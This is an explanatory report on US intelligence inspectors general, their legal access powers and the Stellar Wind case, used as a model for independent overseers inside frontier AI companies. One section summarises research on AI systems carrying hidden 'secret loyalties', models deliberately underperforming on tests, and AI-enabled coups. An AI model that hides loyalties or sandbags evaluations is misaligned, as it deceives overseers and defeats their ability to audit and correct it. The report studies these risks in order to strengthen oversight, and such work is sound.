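# Intelligence Agency Inspectors General as a Model for Overseers at AI Companies

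## What is an intelligence inspector general, and why compare one with an overseer at an AI company?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a United States government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Most large federal agencies have one, including the intelligence agencies. An IG at an intelligence agency does much the same work as an IG at the Department of Agriculture, except that most of the files are secret and hardly anyone outside can check the agency independently. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes IGs established by law, rather than by an agency's own order, as officials meant to be independent and nonpartisan and to prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse.

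### What the office does

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The DNI's office includes the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC IG), whose work extends across those agencies. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* lists that work as audits, inspections, investigations and reviews.

An audit tests accounts, or a programme's performance, against fixed standards. An inspection, which some offices call an evaluation, looks at how well an office or programme works and usually follows looser rules. An investigation starts from an allegation that particular people broke a law or a rule, and the case can be referred to prosecutors at the Justice Department. "Review" is a catch-all term for other work. For example, the CIA IG's office published its 2004 examination of the agency's detention and interrogation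 of prisoners as a "special review".

Most of this work ends in a report, often with recommendations. The law requires the IC IG to recommend corrective action and track whether it happens, but gives the IG no authority to halt a programme, dismiss an official or rewrite a rule. An IG who concludes that a programme is unlawful reports this in writing to the head of the agency that runs it.

The IC IG works under the DNI's general supervision and must keep the DNI informed of problems and abuses. The same law requires the IG to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees, which oversee the intelligence agencies, informed of significant problems and of progress in fixing them. The CIA's IG has a matching duty in the U.S. Code. A director can still reject a recommendation, which would leave the IG weak if no one else heard about it, but legislators with a say over the agency's budget and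 legal powers should find out. The committees are entitled to hear only about "significant" problems, and in practice the IG has to judge which problems those are.

### How the office came about

The CIA appointed its first inspector general (IG) in 1952. The director created the post administratively, chose who filled it and could ignore the IG's findings. In the mid-1970s, the Rockefeller Commission, the Senate's Church Committee and the House's Pike Committee investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, and all three recommended strengthening the office. They complained that the IG had few staff, that the agency paid little attention to the IG's work, and that officials refused to give the IG information. Congress did not turn the recommendations into law.

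Congress passed the Inspector General Act of 1978, which created inspectors general by law in a number of federal agencies. The Act did not cover the CIA, whose director continued to choose its inspector general.

That changed because of the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The CIA's IG investigated the agency's role, and in 1987 the congressional inquiry's final report criticised the quality of that investigation. Senators then worked on a bill to give the IG more independence without obstructing the agency's work or provoking a veto from President George H. W. Bush. David Boren, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, negotiated with Robert Gates, then the deputy national security adviser. Under the resulting 1989 law, the President appoints the CIA's IG and the Senate confirms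 the choice. Frederick Hitz took up the new post in November 1990.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC IG) came two decades later. Congress created the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies. *IC Inspector General*, published by the Office of the DNI, traces the IC IG to the Intelligence Authorization Act of 2010. Charles McCullough, the first IC IG, started in November 2011.

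For nearly forty years after the CIA first had an inspector, the agency's director chose who held the job. A company that appoints its own internal investigator today has roughly the same arrangement as the CIA had in 1952.

### Which inspector covers which agency

No single IG oversees American intelligence. The agencies belong to different departments, and the IGs follow the departments.

| Inspector general | What the office covers |
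|---|---|
| CIA | The CIA |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, which intercepts communications |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office | Each covers its own agency: military intelligence, imagery and mapping, and spy satellites |
| Department of Defense | The whole department, including the NSA, the three agencies in the row above and the intelligence branches of the armed services |
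| Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy | Each covers its own department, including the intelligence work there; Justice includes the FBI |
| IC IG | Programmes and activities within the DNI's responsibility and authority, across agencies |

The IGs' responsibilities overlap. A matter at the NSA might fall to the NSA's IG, the Defense Department's IG and the IC IG at once. When the IC IG and an agency's IG could both take a case, the law requires them to decide quickly which of them will. If they cannot agree, they may ask for help from a forum of all the IGs concerned, and after that the DNI and the head of the affected agency decide. The IC IG chairs the forum, which meets quarterly according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Partnerships*. The IC IG has no authority over the other members, so the common description of the post as "chief watchdog" is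 slightly misleading.

### Compartments and need-to-know

A security clearance lets someone see secrets up to a certain level, but only the ones they need for their job. This restriction is called need-to-know. For the most sensitive work, an agency also sets up a compartment, a category of information open only to named people, no matter how high anyone else's clearance is. Formally admitting someone to a compartment is called reading them in.

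Suppose an agency taps a communications cable and divides the work among four teams:

- The first team builds the recording device and does not know where it will go.
- The second team attaches it to the cable and does not know what it will record.
- The third team writes the software that selects which calls to keep, working from a list of numbers and without knowing which cable they come from.
- The fourth team turns the selected calls into reports, with names removed and no word on how the agency got them.

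This is sensible security, because a spy on any one team can betray only a quarter of the operation. But suppose the cable carries mostly domestic calls, and the law requires a court order that nobody has obtained. No one on the four teams knows enough to notice. The director and a couple of deputies do, because the agency has briefed them on everything, but they approved the plan.

An IG is supposed to be the exception, someone who can look into all four compartments and did not approve the operation. So under the law, compartmentation alone is not enough reason to deny the IC IG access, though the DNI still has a way to stop an inquiry.

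### The same problem inside an AI company

A frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, has its own reasons for internal secrecy. Its most valuable asset is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies that file has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. An obvious precaution is to give fewer employees access to the weights and to tell fewer of them what the next model can do.

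Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that they already use new systems internally, sometimes long before release, and says they might never release the most advanced ones. In a recent case described in Leicht's AI policy essay *Send Them In*, OpenAI revealed about a week after GPT-6 Astra's public release that it was already running a stronger model internally on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

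Barriers of this kind may not bind a company's senior leaders, a central worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an April report from the research group Forethought. Davidson and colleagues expect that as models become more dangerous, ordinary employees will lose full access, while a chief executive will be able to demand unrestricted and unmonitored use by citing productivity or legal liability. Researchers need access to the newest model because they work on it, but once AI systems do that work, few people besides senior leaders may have any reason to see it. At the time of the report, companies had no obligation to tell the public what their internal models could do.

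The report's subject is the seizure of a state by a small group, or even one person, using AI. It identifies three risk factors.

*Singular loyalty.* A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse by disobeying orders, resigning or going to the press. AI systems that answer to one leader would remove that check. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management rejects them, arguing that they would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out instructions that the engineers it replaced might have refused.

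A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group against its stated purpose. A chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually, governments and armies could be using systems with the same secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. They expect it to become much easier once AI does that work.

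*Exclusive access.* A few people could end up with sole access to the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. This would happen partly because fewer companies can afford to compete and partly because access narrows inside each company. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors worse. Someone with sole use of the best model could hide a loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss, or instruct a loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

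These are forecasts about AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and militaries giving important work to AI. Even if the coup scenarios are far-fetched, the organisational point applies to any company whose leaders can see everything and whose other staff cannot. In such a company, it would be hard to catch an executive who buried a bad test result or kept an unmonitored copy of a model for private use.

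Evidence of such conduct would be in several places. To find a secret loyalty, Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code, the history of changes to that code and other relevant logs. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors looked for an objective deliberately hidden in a model. Auditors who could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Signs of exclusive access would appear in records of who used which model and how much computing power they used. Because Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious insider threat, they also want security that holds against executives, which would be hard for a security chief who reports to the chief executive to provide.

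An official who met all those requirements would look much like an IG. This report uses "company overseer" to mean an official inside a frontier AI company who has access to all its projects and a duty to report to people beyond its executives.

The report's own suggestion to divide model development among separate teams strengthens the case. Davidson and colleagues propose this to make secret loyalties harder to insert. One team might write the document describing how the model should behave, another the general code for turning such documents into training data, and another the data for the particular model, while a fourth might run the training. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to corrupt the model, but presumably also harder to notice that somebody else had, as with the four teams on the cable. Dividing the work is worth doing, but only someone who can see across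 the teams can fill the gap it leaves.

An alternative is less secrecy. Davidson and colleagues would ideally make information about capabilities, computing use and safeguards public. Where that is too dangerous, they want it shared with many employees, officials, legislators and independent auditors. Wide sharing has an advantage over any single watchdog because a leader cannot dismiss or win over everyone who knows. The IG model is for information that a company has good reason to keep from nearly everyone. Even then, it adds a security risk, because foreign intelligence services would like to recruit an overseer who can see every project.

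### Who has drawn the comparison

Michael Atkinson is the former official best placed to make the comparison. He was Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) from May 2018 until President Trump removed him in April 2020. *Where is the investment in AI oversight asks inspector general* (Strout, 2019) describes the semiannual report to Congress that his office released on 30 May 2019. In that report, Atkinson observed that the government planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but he saw little sign that overseeing that AI was a priority. He warned that this mismatch could produce an "accountability deficit". He made AI oversight one of his office's five programme objectives and brought in experts to brief the other intelligence IGs.

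After leaving government, Atkinson widened the argument. In *Deep integrity*, an opinion piece in The Hill that seems from its references to date from spring 2021, he wrote that oversight lacked money and will outside government too, and that much of the burden would fall on lawyers and compliance officers. He also wanted AI systems themselves to report wrongdoing and cooperate with audits. "AI Weapons Need Human Safeguards", his article of 25 October 2021 for the technology news site The Information, opens with Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had gone public with concerns about the company's AI systems. Atkinson predicted that more AI whistleblowers would follow and argued that people must keep the ability to speak up about AI's harms.

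Atkinson described Haugen's complaint as an "urgent concern", which in intelligence law means a serious complaint about an intelligence activity that an employee may take to Congress through the IG. The term applies to Facebook only by analogy, since Haugen had no IG to go to. Atkinson also used it for his own 2019 warning about funding, although that had appeared in a routine report. His articles are good evidence that a former IC IG saw the same gap in companies as in government. In them he pleads for money and for protection of people who speak up, but he does not propose a design for an office.

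Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an inspector general inside a private AI company. The closest explicit suggestion comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes a Special Inspector General to oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks) if the United States brought it under direct federal control. Congress has created such posts for single programmes, including the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue that followed the 2008 financial crisis. She wants a new office because existing IGs are unlikely to have staff who can tell whether a safety technique works or only appears to. She notes that IGs are already allowed to investigate a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, which could cover catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that the wording suits risks whose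 nature and timing experts dispute. An IG for a federal project could report to Congress, while a private company has no such body already in place.

For private companies, the nearest proposals come from corporate governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses a team that assures a company's board about how well the company manages risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign that task to someone. An internal auditor can be independent of the executives, but the biggest difference from an IG is that the auditor's reports ordinarily go no further than the board.

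Leicht would instead have staff from independent evaluation organisations work permanently inside the labs. They could read internal messages and logs, ask to speak with executives, and contact the government directly. He wants them to watch the company and not just its models, because many of the worst risks arise from decisions made long before a model is released. This is close to an IG's job, but the evaluators would belong to an outside organisation and have little practical authority beyond what the government asked of them. Leicht concedes that people who work in a lab every day may come to sympathise with it, and calls this an open problem.

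## What does the law let an inspector general see, and who can refuse?

Most of the IC IG's powers come from one law, section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. As of April 2026, Congress had last changed it in December 2024, when it revised the rules on complaints and on giving classified information to the IG but left the clauses on access unaltered. Those clauses give the IC IG a very broad right of access, but they also allow the official who supervises the IG to end an inquiry altogether.

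### People, papers and places

The IC IG may question any employee of any intelligence agency or contractor if the work requires it. Private firms build and run many intelligence systems, so a right to question only government staff would exclude some of the people who know the most.

The IG has an equally broad right to documents, with "direct access" to all records and other materials that relate to the programmes the office oversees. "Direct" presumably means that the IG can go to whoever holds a file and need not accept management's summary. The IG also decides which investigations are "necessary or desirable", can put witnesses under oath, and has a right to see the DNI promptly. The IC IG can enter any place an agency occupies after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own IG.

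In the earlier example of the tapped cable, the IG could interview the engineers who built the recording device, read the list of numbers given to the software team, ask for the legal advice and visit the site.

An IG's staff need security clearances. The law requires the IG to ensure that staff hold the right ones and gives the IG the final say over hiring, but it leaves many security decisions about those staff to other officials. An agency could therefore delay an inquiry without refusing anything, by taking a long time to clear the inspector.

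People can also bring information to the IG without being asked. Under the 2024 changes, a person who follows the proper security procedures may give the IG classified information even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement or lack clearance for it. This helps an employee who comes across a compartment by accident and objects to what is in it.

### What "in and of itself" leaves open

Under the most important clause for secret programmes, neither the level of classification nor compartmentation (limiting access to a list of approved people) is, "in and of itself", a sufficient reason to deny the IG material. Without this rule, anyone who ran a compartment could keep the IG out by leaving the IG's staff off the list, and the most sensitive programmes would get the least inspection.

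However, Congress did not write that the IG must always get the material. It ruled out one reason standing alone, so an official can offer a different reason, or offer compartmentation along with something else. Three possibilities are easy to imagine:

- The file does not relate to any programme the IG oversees.
- Showing it to more people would endanger a source or break a promise to a foreign government.
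- Another law restricts who may see that kind of record.

The statute doesn't list acceptable reasons or name anyone to settle a dispute between the official and the IG. Danger to a source is an especially awkward reason, because agencies often create compartments to protect sources. An official who gives that reason comes close to citing the compartment itself, which is the forbidden reason.

The general statute that governs most federal IGs deals with conflicting laws more firmly. It grants access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. An official therefore cannot lawfully refuse access by citing a secrecy law that doesn't mention the IG.

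Advocates from different political camps pressed for strong access rights. *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked a Justice Department legal opinion on IG access and suggested adding the words "notwithstanding any other law". Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that an IG who makes a proper request should not have to negotiate with agency leaders, even over classified records (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*).

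Neither section 3033 nor the CIA's statute has a "notwithstanding" clause, so on this point the IG responsible for the country's most secret programmes has a weaker right of access than the IG at the Department of Agriculture.

### The Director's power to stop an inquiry

The DNI may forbid the IC IG to begin, continue or finish any investigation, inspection, audit or review, but only after determining that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests" of the United States. The statute does not define those interests, require the DNI to consult anyone beforehand, or provide an appeal.

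The DNI must still send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons, classified as necessary, within seven days. When sending it, the DNI must notify the IG and provide a copy, as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods permits. The IG may then send the committees comments, but if the DNI withholds the copy, the IG will have to write them without having read the statement.

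This power applies to whole inquiries, so on a plain reading the DNI cannot use it to withhold one document while the rest of the inquiry continues. A DNI who wants to protect a single document must either stop the inquiry and explain why, or refuse less formally and accept that the IG may report the refusal.

The power also covers inquiries into the DNI's own conduct, which is its most obvious weakness. Another clause gives some protection by requiring the IG to notify the intelligence committees immediately once an inquiry focuses on a current or former senior official, including the DNI. The committees should therefore already know about such an inquiry when the DNI stops it, unless the DNI acts before it focuses on an official.

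The IC IG also needs the DNI's agreement to request information from other federal agencies, or from state and local ones. Even if the DNI agrees, a federal agency has to help only as far as is practicable and its own legal restrictions allow. A DNI who refuses does not have to send the committees a statement within seven days, though the IG could report the disagreement. The CIA's IG can make such requests without asking the CIA director.

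### Subpoenas reach outsiders, not agencies

The IC IG can use a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, to obtain documents, data and physical objects, and a federal court can enforce it. For example, the IG could demand maintenance records from a telephone company that owned the tapped cable, and go to a judge if the company refused.

The IG cannot subpoena the agency that tapped the cable. For evidence held by any part of the federal government, the IG must use "procedures other than by subpoenas", which in practice means requesting the evidence and complaining if the agency refuses. Enforcing a subpoena against an agency would require one part of the executive branch to ask a judge to give orders to another. Another clause forbids the IG to issue a subpoena "for, or on behalf of" an intelligence agency, apparently to stop agencies from using the IG's power to collect information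 for themselves.

The subpoena clause also does not expressly let the IC IG make a witness attend and testify. The right to question people covers employees of the agencies and their contractors, so an official who resigns can probably decline an interview, and can no longer be dismissed for refusing.

### How a refusal comes to light

Since the IG cannot subpoena an agency, the right of access depends on penalties for people who refuse and on Congress hearing about it.

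If an employee or a contractor's employee fails to cooperate, the DNI must take "appropriate" administrative action or recommend that another official take it. That can mean losing a job or a contract, but management decides what is appropriate. The risk of a penalty gives a programme manager a good reason to cooperate, unless the manager is refusing because the DNI wants the file withheld.

Congress receives regular information through the IG's half-yearly reports. The IG sends them to the DNI by 30 April and 31 October, and the DNI has 30 days to pass each one to the intelligence committees and may add comments. Each report must certify "whether or not" the IG has had full and direct access to all relevant information. This makes it hard for an IG to stay silent about obstruction, because doing so would mean signing a false certification. But an IG can only certify access to what the IG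 knows about, so an IG whose office has never been told about a compartment can sincerely report full access.

An IG who cannot obtain "significant documentary information" after "exhausting all possible alternatives" must immediately notify the intelligence committees and report to them, rather than wait for the half-yearly report. The same applies when the IG and the DNI cannot resolve a disagreement that affects the IG's work. These reports go directly to the committees, not through the DNI, which makes them the IG's best response to a refusal.

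These provisions have two weaknesses. First, an IG could need months to exhaust "all possible alternatives," particularly if each official in turn promises to look into the matter. Second, the clause on missing evidence covers only documents, so if an agency refuses to produce a witness, the IG would have to treat that as an unresolved disagreement with the DNI.

### How the CIA and the Defense Department differ

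The other intelligence IGs work under similar laws with some important differences. The Defense Department's rules matter particularly because they reach the NSA.

| Inspector general | Who can intervene | What the power covers | Ground | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC IG | DNI | Any inquiry | Vital national security interests | DNI's reasons within 7 days |
| CIA | CIA director | Any inquiry or subpoena | Vital national security interests | Director's reasons within 7 days |
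| NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office | Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the DNI | Audits, investigations and access to information | Vital national security interests | Secretary's reasons within 7 days |
| Department of Defense | Secretary of Defense | Audits, investigations, subpoenas and access to information on sensitive subjects | National security interests | IG's statement within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |

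**The CIA.** Section 3517 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the CIA's IG direct access to all records relating to the agency's programmes. That ought to include compartmented records, but the section has no clause about classification or compartmentation. A CIA official who refuses access because records are compartmented therefore does not break an express rule, as an official who refused the IC IG for that reason would.

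The CIA director can also block a subpoena. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency*, Congress gave the IG subpoena power in 1997 and gave the director a veto over it in the same law. Before that, the IG's half-yearly reports had to describe cases where the office had missed evidence because it could not issue a subpoena. The director can step in only after the IG has decided to open, continue or finish a particular inquiry, or to issue a particular subpoena, so the director apparently cannot declare a subject off limits in advance. The law does not word the DNI's power this way.

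Congress asked the CIA's IG to certify "that" access has been full, while the IC IG certifies "whether or not" it has. Read literally, the CIA wording provides only for certifying full access, so an IG who had been refused something would presumably have to withhold or qualify the certificate. Both IGs must notify the intelligence committees immediately if they still cannot get significant documents.

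**The Defense Department.** The DNI and the CIA director exercise only "general supervision" over their IGs, but the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the Defense Department's IG under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for work on subjects that include intelligence, counterintelligence, sensitive operational plans, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

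On those subjects the Secretary can stop an audit or investigation, or let it continue but deny the IG particular information. The Secretary must find this necessary for "national security interests", which don't have to be "vital". Congress also hears about the intervention more slowly. The IG has 30 days to report it, and the Secretary then has another 30 to give reasons, so the reasons can arrive two months after the decision. The recipients include the armed services committees of both chambers.

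In other respects, this IG has more power than the IC IG. The "notwithstanding" clause applies to the Defense Department, so officials cannot use ordinary secrecy laws to refuse the IG access. The Federation of American Scientists' undated post *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* describes a department instruction under which only the Secretary may block the IG's access to records, provided the IG's staff have the right clearances. The IG can also subpoena people outside the federal government to testify, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. But the Secretary's blocking power comes from a law that names the IG and limits the IG's access. The "notwithstanding" clause exempts such laws, so the Secretary can still refuse.

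**The NSA.** A separate provision of the U.S. Code covers the IGs of the NSA and the Defense Department's three other intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Defense can stop their audits and investigations or deny them information, but must consult the DNI and explain the decision within seven days to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers. These IGs, like the IC IG, may send the committees comments.

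The provision does not give the director of the NSA this power. This arrangement seems better than the CIA's, in which the head of the agency under inspection decides whether the inspection continues. The Secretary may also have approved the programme, but the Secretary is outside the agency. The equivalent for a company overseer would be to take the decision away from the chief executive.

The heads of other departments that do intelligence work have similar powers. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice* puts that department's IG under the Attorney General's control when an inquiry needs sensitive information about intelligence. Another provision of the Code lets the Treasury Secretary bar the Treasury's IG from sensitive information or stop an investigation that needs it.

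These powers are exceptions even within the IG system. At Amtrak or the Smithsonian Institution, the head of the organisation may not stop the IG from conducting an audit or investigation. Congress made the exceptions because an inquiry can spread secrets. For example, an IG's report on a spy inside a foreign government adds people and documents that could expose the spy. That is a fair reason to have some way of stopping an inquiry, but it does not explain why the person with that power should so often be the person responsible for the programme.

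### How often have officials used these powers?

There appears to be no published count of how often a DNI or a Secretary of Defense has stopped an IG's inquiry. A DNI sends the reasons to the committees, in a classified statement if necessary, and the law does not require anyone to announce that the statement exists. The CIA director's explanations go to the committees the same way. The lack of public cases therefore does not show that nobody has used these powers.

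A DoD Office of Inspector General document lists an internal policy, dated 28 June 2004, on the statement to Congress about the Secretary's use of these powers. The office had evidently prepared for the possibility that a Secretary would use them, but the policy is not evidence that one had.

Even a count would miss part of the effect. An IG who expects the DNI to stop an inquiry may choose not to open it, or may narrow it until the DNI has no objection, and neither decision would produce a statement to Congress. But a yearly total without details would reveal very little sensitive information, and outsiders could at least see from it whether the DNI uses these powers routinely or only in emergencies.

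### A refused file, step by step

Suppose an inspector from the IC IG's office wants the file on the tapped cable. The file shows where the recording device is and what legal authority the agency relied on. The IC IG and the agency's own IG have agreed that the IC IG will take the case, and the IC IG has given the agency's head reasonable notice.

1. **The refusal, 1 April.** The programme manager refuses because the inspector is not in the compartment. That reason is not enough by itself. The manager then adds that the file would expose a foreign partner, and the statute no longer gives a clear answer. It also sets no number of days within which the manager must produce the file.

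2. **The appeal to the DNI.** The IG uses the right of prompt access to the DNI and asks for an order releasing the file. The IG can also point out the DNI's duty to act against staff who fail to cooperate. The DNI has no fixed deadline for deciding. If the DNI orders the release, the dispute is over.

3. **A formal ban.** Suppose instead that on 20 April the DNI forbids the IG to continue, citing vital national security interests. The DNI must send reasons to the intelligence committees by 27 April and inform the IG at the same time. The IG may reply to the committees, with no deadline for doing so. The inquiry stays closed unless the DNI relents.

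4. **No ban and no file.** The DNI might do neither, perhaps by asking for more time or suggesting a summary. Once the IG has run out of alternatives, or concludes that the disagreement with the DNI cannot be resolved, the IG must notify the committees immediately. "Immediately" runs from that point, though, and not from the refusal on 1 April. A patient IG could let the matter drift for a long while.

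5. **The half-yearly report.** The reporting period ends on 30 September. By 31 October the IG must report to the DNI and certify whether access was full, which in this case it was not. If the report arrives on the last permitted day, the DNI has until 30 November to forward it. If the IG has sent no earlier warning, the committees could learn of the refusal eight months after it happened. Had the manager refused one day earlier, on 31 March, it would have fallen into the previous period and the committees would have heard by 30 May.

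The IG can take no further step under the statute and cannot subpoena the file. The committees can question the DNI in a closed hearing or use their influence over the agency's budget.

The dates would change if the Defense Department's IG had asked the NSA for the same file. The Secretary could withhold that one file on 20 April and let the rest of the investigation continue. The IG would have until 20 May to tell Congress, and if the IG used all of that time, the Secretary would have until 19 June to give reasons.

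## Do inspectors general get into the most secret programmes in practice?

Inspectors general have gained access to some of the most secret programmes the United States has run, but often late, and sometimes without the documents they most needed. The NSA's IG learned of a warrantless surveillance programme ten months after it began. The CIA's IG learned of the agency's secret interrogations only after a prisoner had died. The Justice Department IG's office spent six years arguing for files it had already identified.

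### Who knew about Stellar Wind before the inspector

On 4 October 2001, just over three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised an NSA surveillance programme, code-named Stellar Wind, that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) appeared to forbid. FISA generally required the government to get an order from a special secret court before carrying out electronic surveillance inside the country for intelligence purposes. The NSA ran Stellar Wind without these orders. It intercepted communications entering or leaving the United States if it had reason to believe that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. It also collected phone and internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, without the content.

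Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days until it lapsed in February 2007. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later told investigators that the President decided every request to read in someone who wasn't running the operation, including Justice Department officials. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes his account. The report and the NSA's own records show the order in which people found out about the programme.

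| Date | Who learned of the programme |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | The NSA's general counsel |
| 10 October 2001 | The head of the NSA office that checks compliance with surveillance rules |
| 25 October 2001 | The senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees |
| 31 January 2002 | The presiding judge of the FISA court |
| 13 August 2002 | The NSA's IG |
| Early 2004 | The Deputy Attorney General |
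| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions |
| January 2006 | Most of the FISA court's other judges, after The New York Times had revealed part of the programme |

More than 500 people had been cleared for the programme by June 2002, two months before the NSA's inspector general was, according to an NSA document quoted by the digital rights group EFF. Telephone companies had been supplying call records since November 2001, so some of their staff were helping to run the programme before the inspector general knew it existed.

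The NSA Office of the Inspector General could not determine exactly why the IG was not cleared for the programme sooner, but a working draft of its 2009 review, which Edward Snowden later leaked, gives three explanations. The NSA's general counsel said the President would not allow it earlier. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, thought it had not been appropriate while operations were still settling down and nobody knew how long the programme would last. Joel Brenner, the IG, said he had started only in April 2002, so officials might have been reluctant to clear a new IG or an acting one. By August, Hayden wanted the IG involved, and he later recalled having to "make a case" to the White House.

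Hayden's explanation is the weakest of the three. A new programme with unsettled procedures is more likely to break its own rules than an old one, and nobody inspected this one independently for its first ten months. Telling the IG would also have added little risk of a leak, since Brenner shared the authorisations with only two of his staff, a small addition to a group of 500.

The NSA's IG had less legal protection in 2001 than now. The director appointed the IG, and Congress did not bring the office under the Inspector General Act until 2010. But today's law might not have changed the outcome. The Secretary of Defense must now explain to Congress a decision to deny the NSA's IG information. That rule is easiest to apply when the IG has requested something, and in 2001 the IG's office did not know there was anything to request.

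### What the NSA's inspector did once inside

When Hayden gave Brenner access to the programme, he let him study the President's authorisations in his office but told him not to copy them. Brenner recalls in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* (2021) that he copied them anyway and kept the copies in a safe, because he did not want to answer for a huge surveillance programme without a record of its terms. He suspects that Hayden knew about the copies.

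Brenner then had to decide how to inspect a programme only a few months old. IGs often wait until a programme is well established before auditing it, which keeps them out of decisions they will later judge. Brenner thought that if he waited, he might have nothing to audit, because he could not demand data that nobody had kept. His office therefore began with reviews of how the programme was running. It asked for written procedures that it doubted existed, expecting the request to force managers to write them. It also wanted a record of who had approved each interception and on what facts.

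The programme's manager never refused, but she kept finding reasons to delay. Brenner went to the programme's workspace and told the staff that the secret would come out one day, and that they would be testifying on television if the office could not show that they had followed the President's orders exactly. He describes this as the turning point. He was writing about his own success almost two decades later, but the office's reports confirm that it found real problems.

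The first two violations that the NSA Office of the Inspector General investigated were unintentional. Hardly any of the staff running the programme had been allowed to read the authorisation they were supposed to obey. According to its declassified appendices, the office thought it unreasonable to punish people for breaking an order they hadn't seen, particularly one too complicated to memorise. It recommended that Hayden set out the terms in formal letters to the people doing the work. The Vice President's counsel, David Addington, had refused to let them see the terms, but Hayden issued the first such letter on 4 March 2003.

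In February 2003 the NSA inspector general's office discovered that some violations had never been reported to the officials who oversaw the agency's compliance with the law, because none of them had clearance to read the reports. On the IG's advice, the NSA began to notify the President's counsel of violations. It also changed its quarterly statement to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advises the President on unlawful intelligence activity. The NSA had previously stated that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what the statement described, and it now added an exception for anything "disclosed to the President". The
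 change made the statement accurate, but the NSA was now reporting the details to the White House, which had insisted on the secrecy.

From August 2002 until the programme ended, the office issued 14 of these notifications and 12 or 13 formal reports (both figures appear in its final report). One led to the replacement of the programme's manager. In another, the office warned that a continuing lack of clear written procedures created an undue risk of accidental violations. Congress saw little of this at the time. The report on the first two violations reached the Senate intelligence committee on 31 May 2006 and its House counterpart on 2 January 2008, after the programme had ended.

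Brenner was also not allowed to read the most important document, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that the programme was lawful. The rest of the executive branch normally treats that office's legal advice as binding. Hayden and the NSA's general counsel were not allowed to read the opinion either. On 8 December 2003, Brenner asked Addington for access. Addington's office told him that the request should come from Hayden, according to a timeline in the reports of the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009). The next day Brenner wrote to Hayden asking him to make the request.

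From mid-2003, two new Justice Department lawyers who could read the opinion, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious faults in it. They concluded that it misdescribed parts of the programme and ignored a section of FISA on surveillance in wartime. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for the sick Attorney General John Ashcroft, refused to certify the programme. White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital room but failed to get his approval, and President Bush renewed the programme without the department's signature. Comey and several others considered resigning. Eight days after the renewal, Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk.

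Until then, NSA leaders, including the IG, had read the authorisation as permitting that collection. Brenner privately doubted that the programme was constitutional, but his office was checking whether staff followed the President's order, and it did not have the legal opinion that was supposed to make the order lawful. An inspector in that position can find many violations and still miss the largest legal problem.

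### The joint review of 2009

A full inquiry began only after the programme had ended. In July 2008 Congress ordered the IGs of the participating agencies to review it, and five of them reported a year later. They interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents, including the authorisations and legal opinions.

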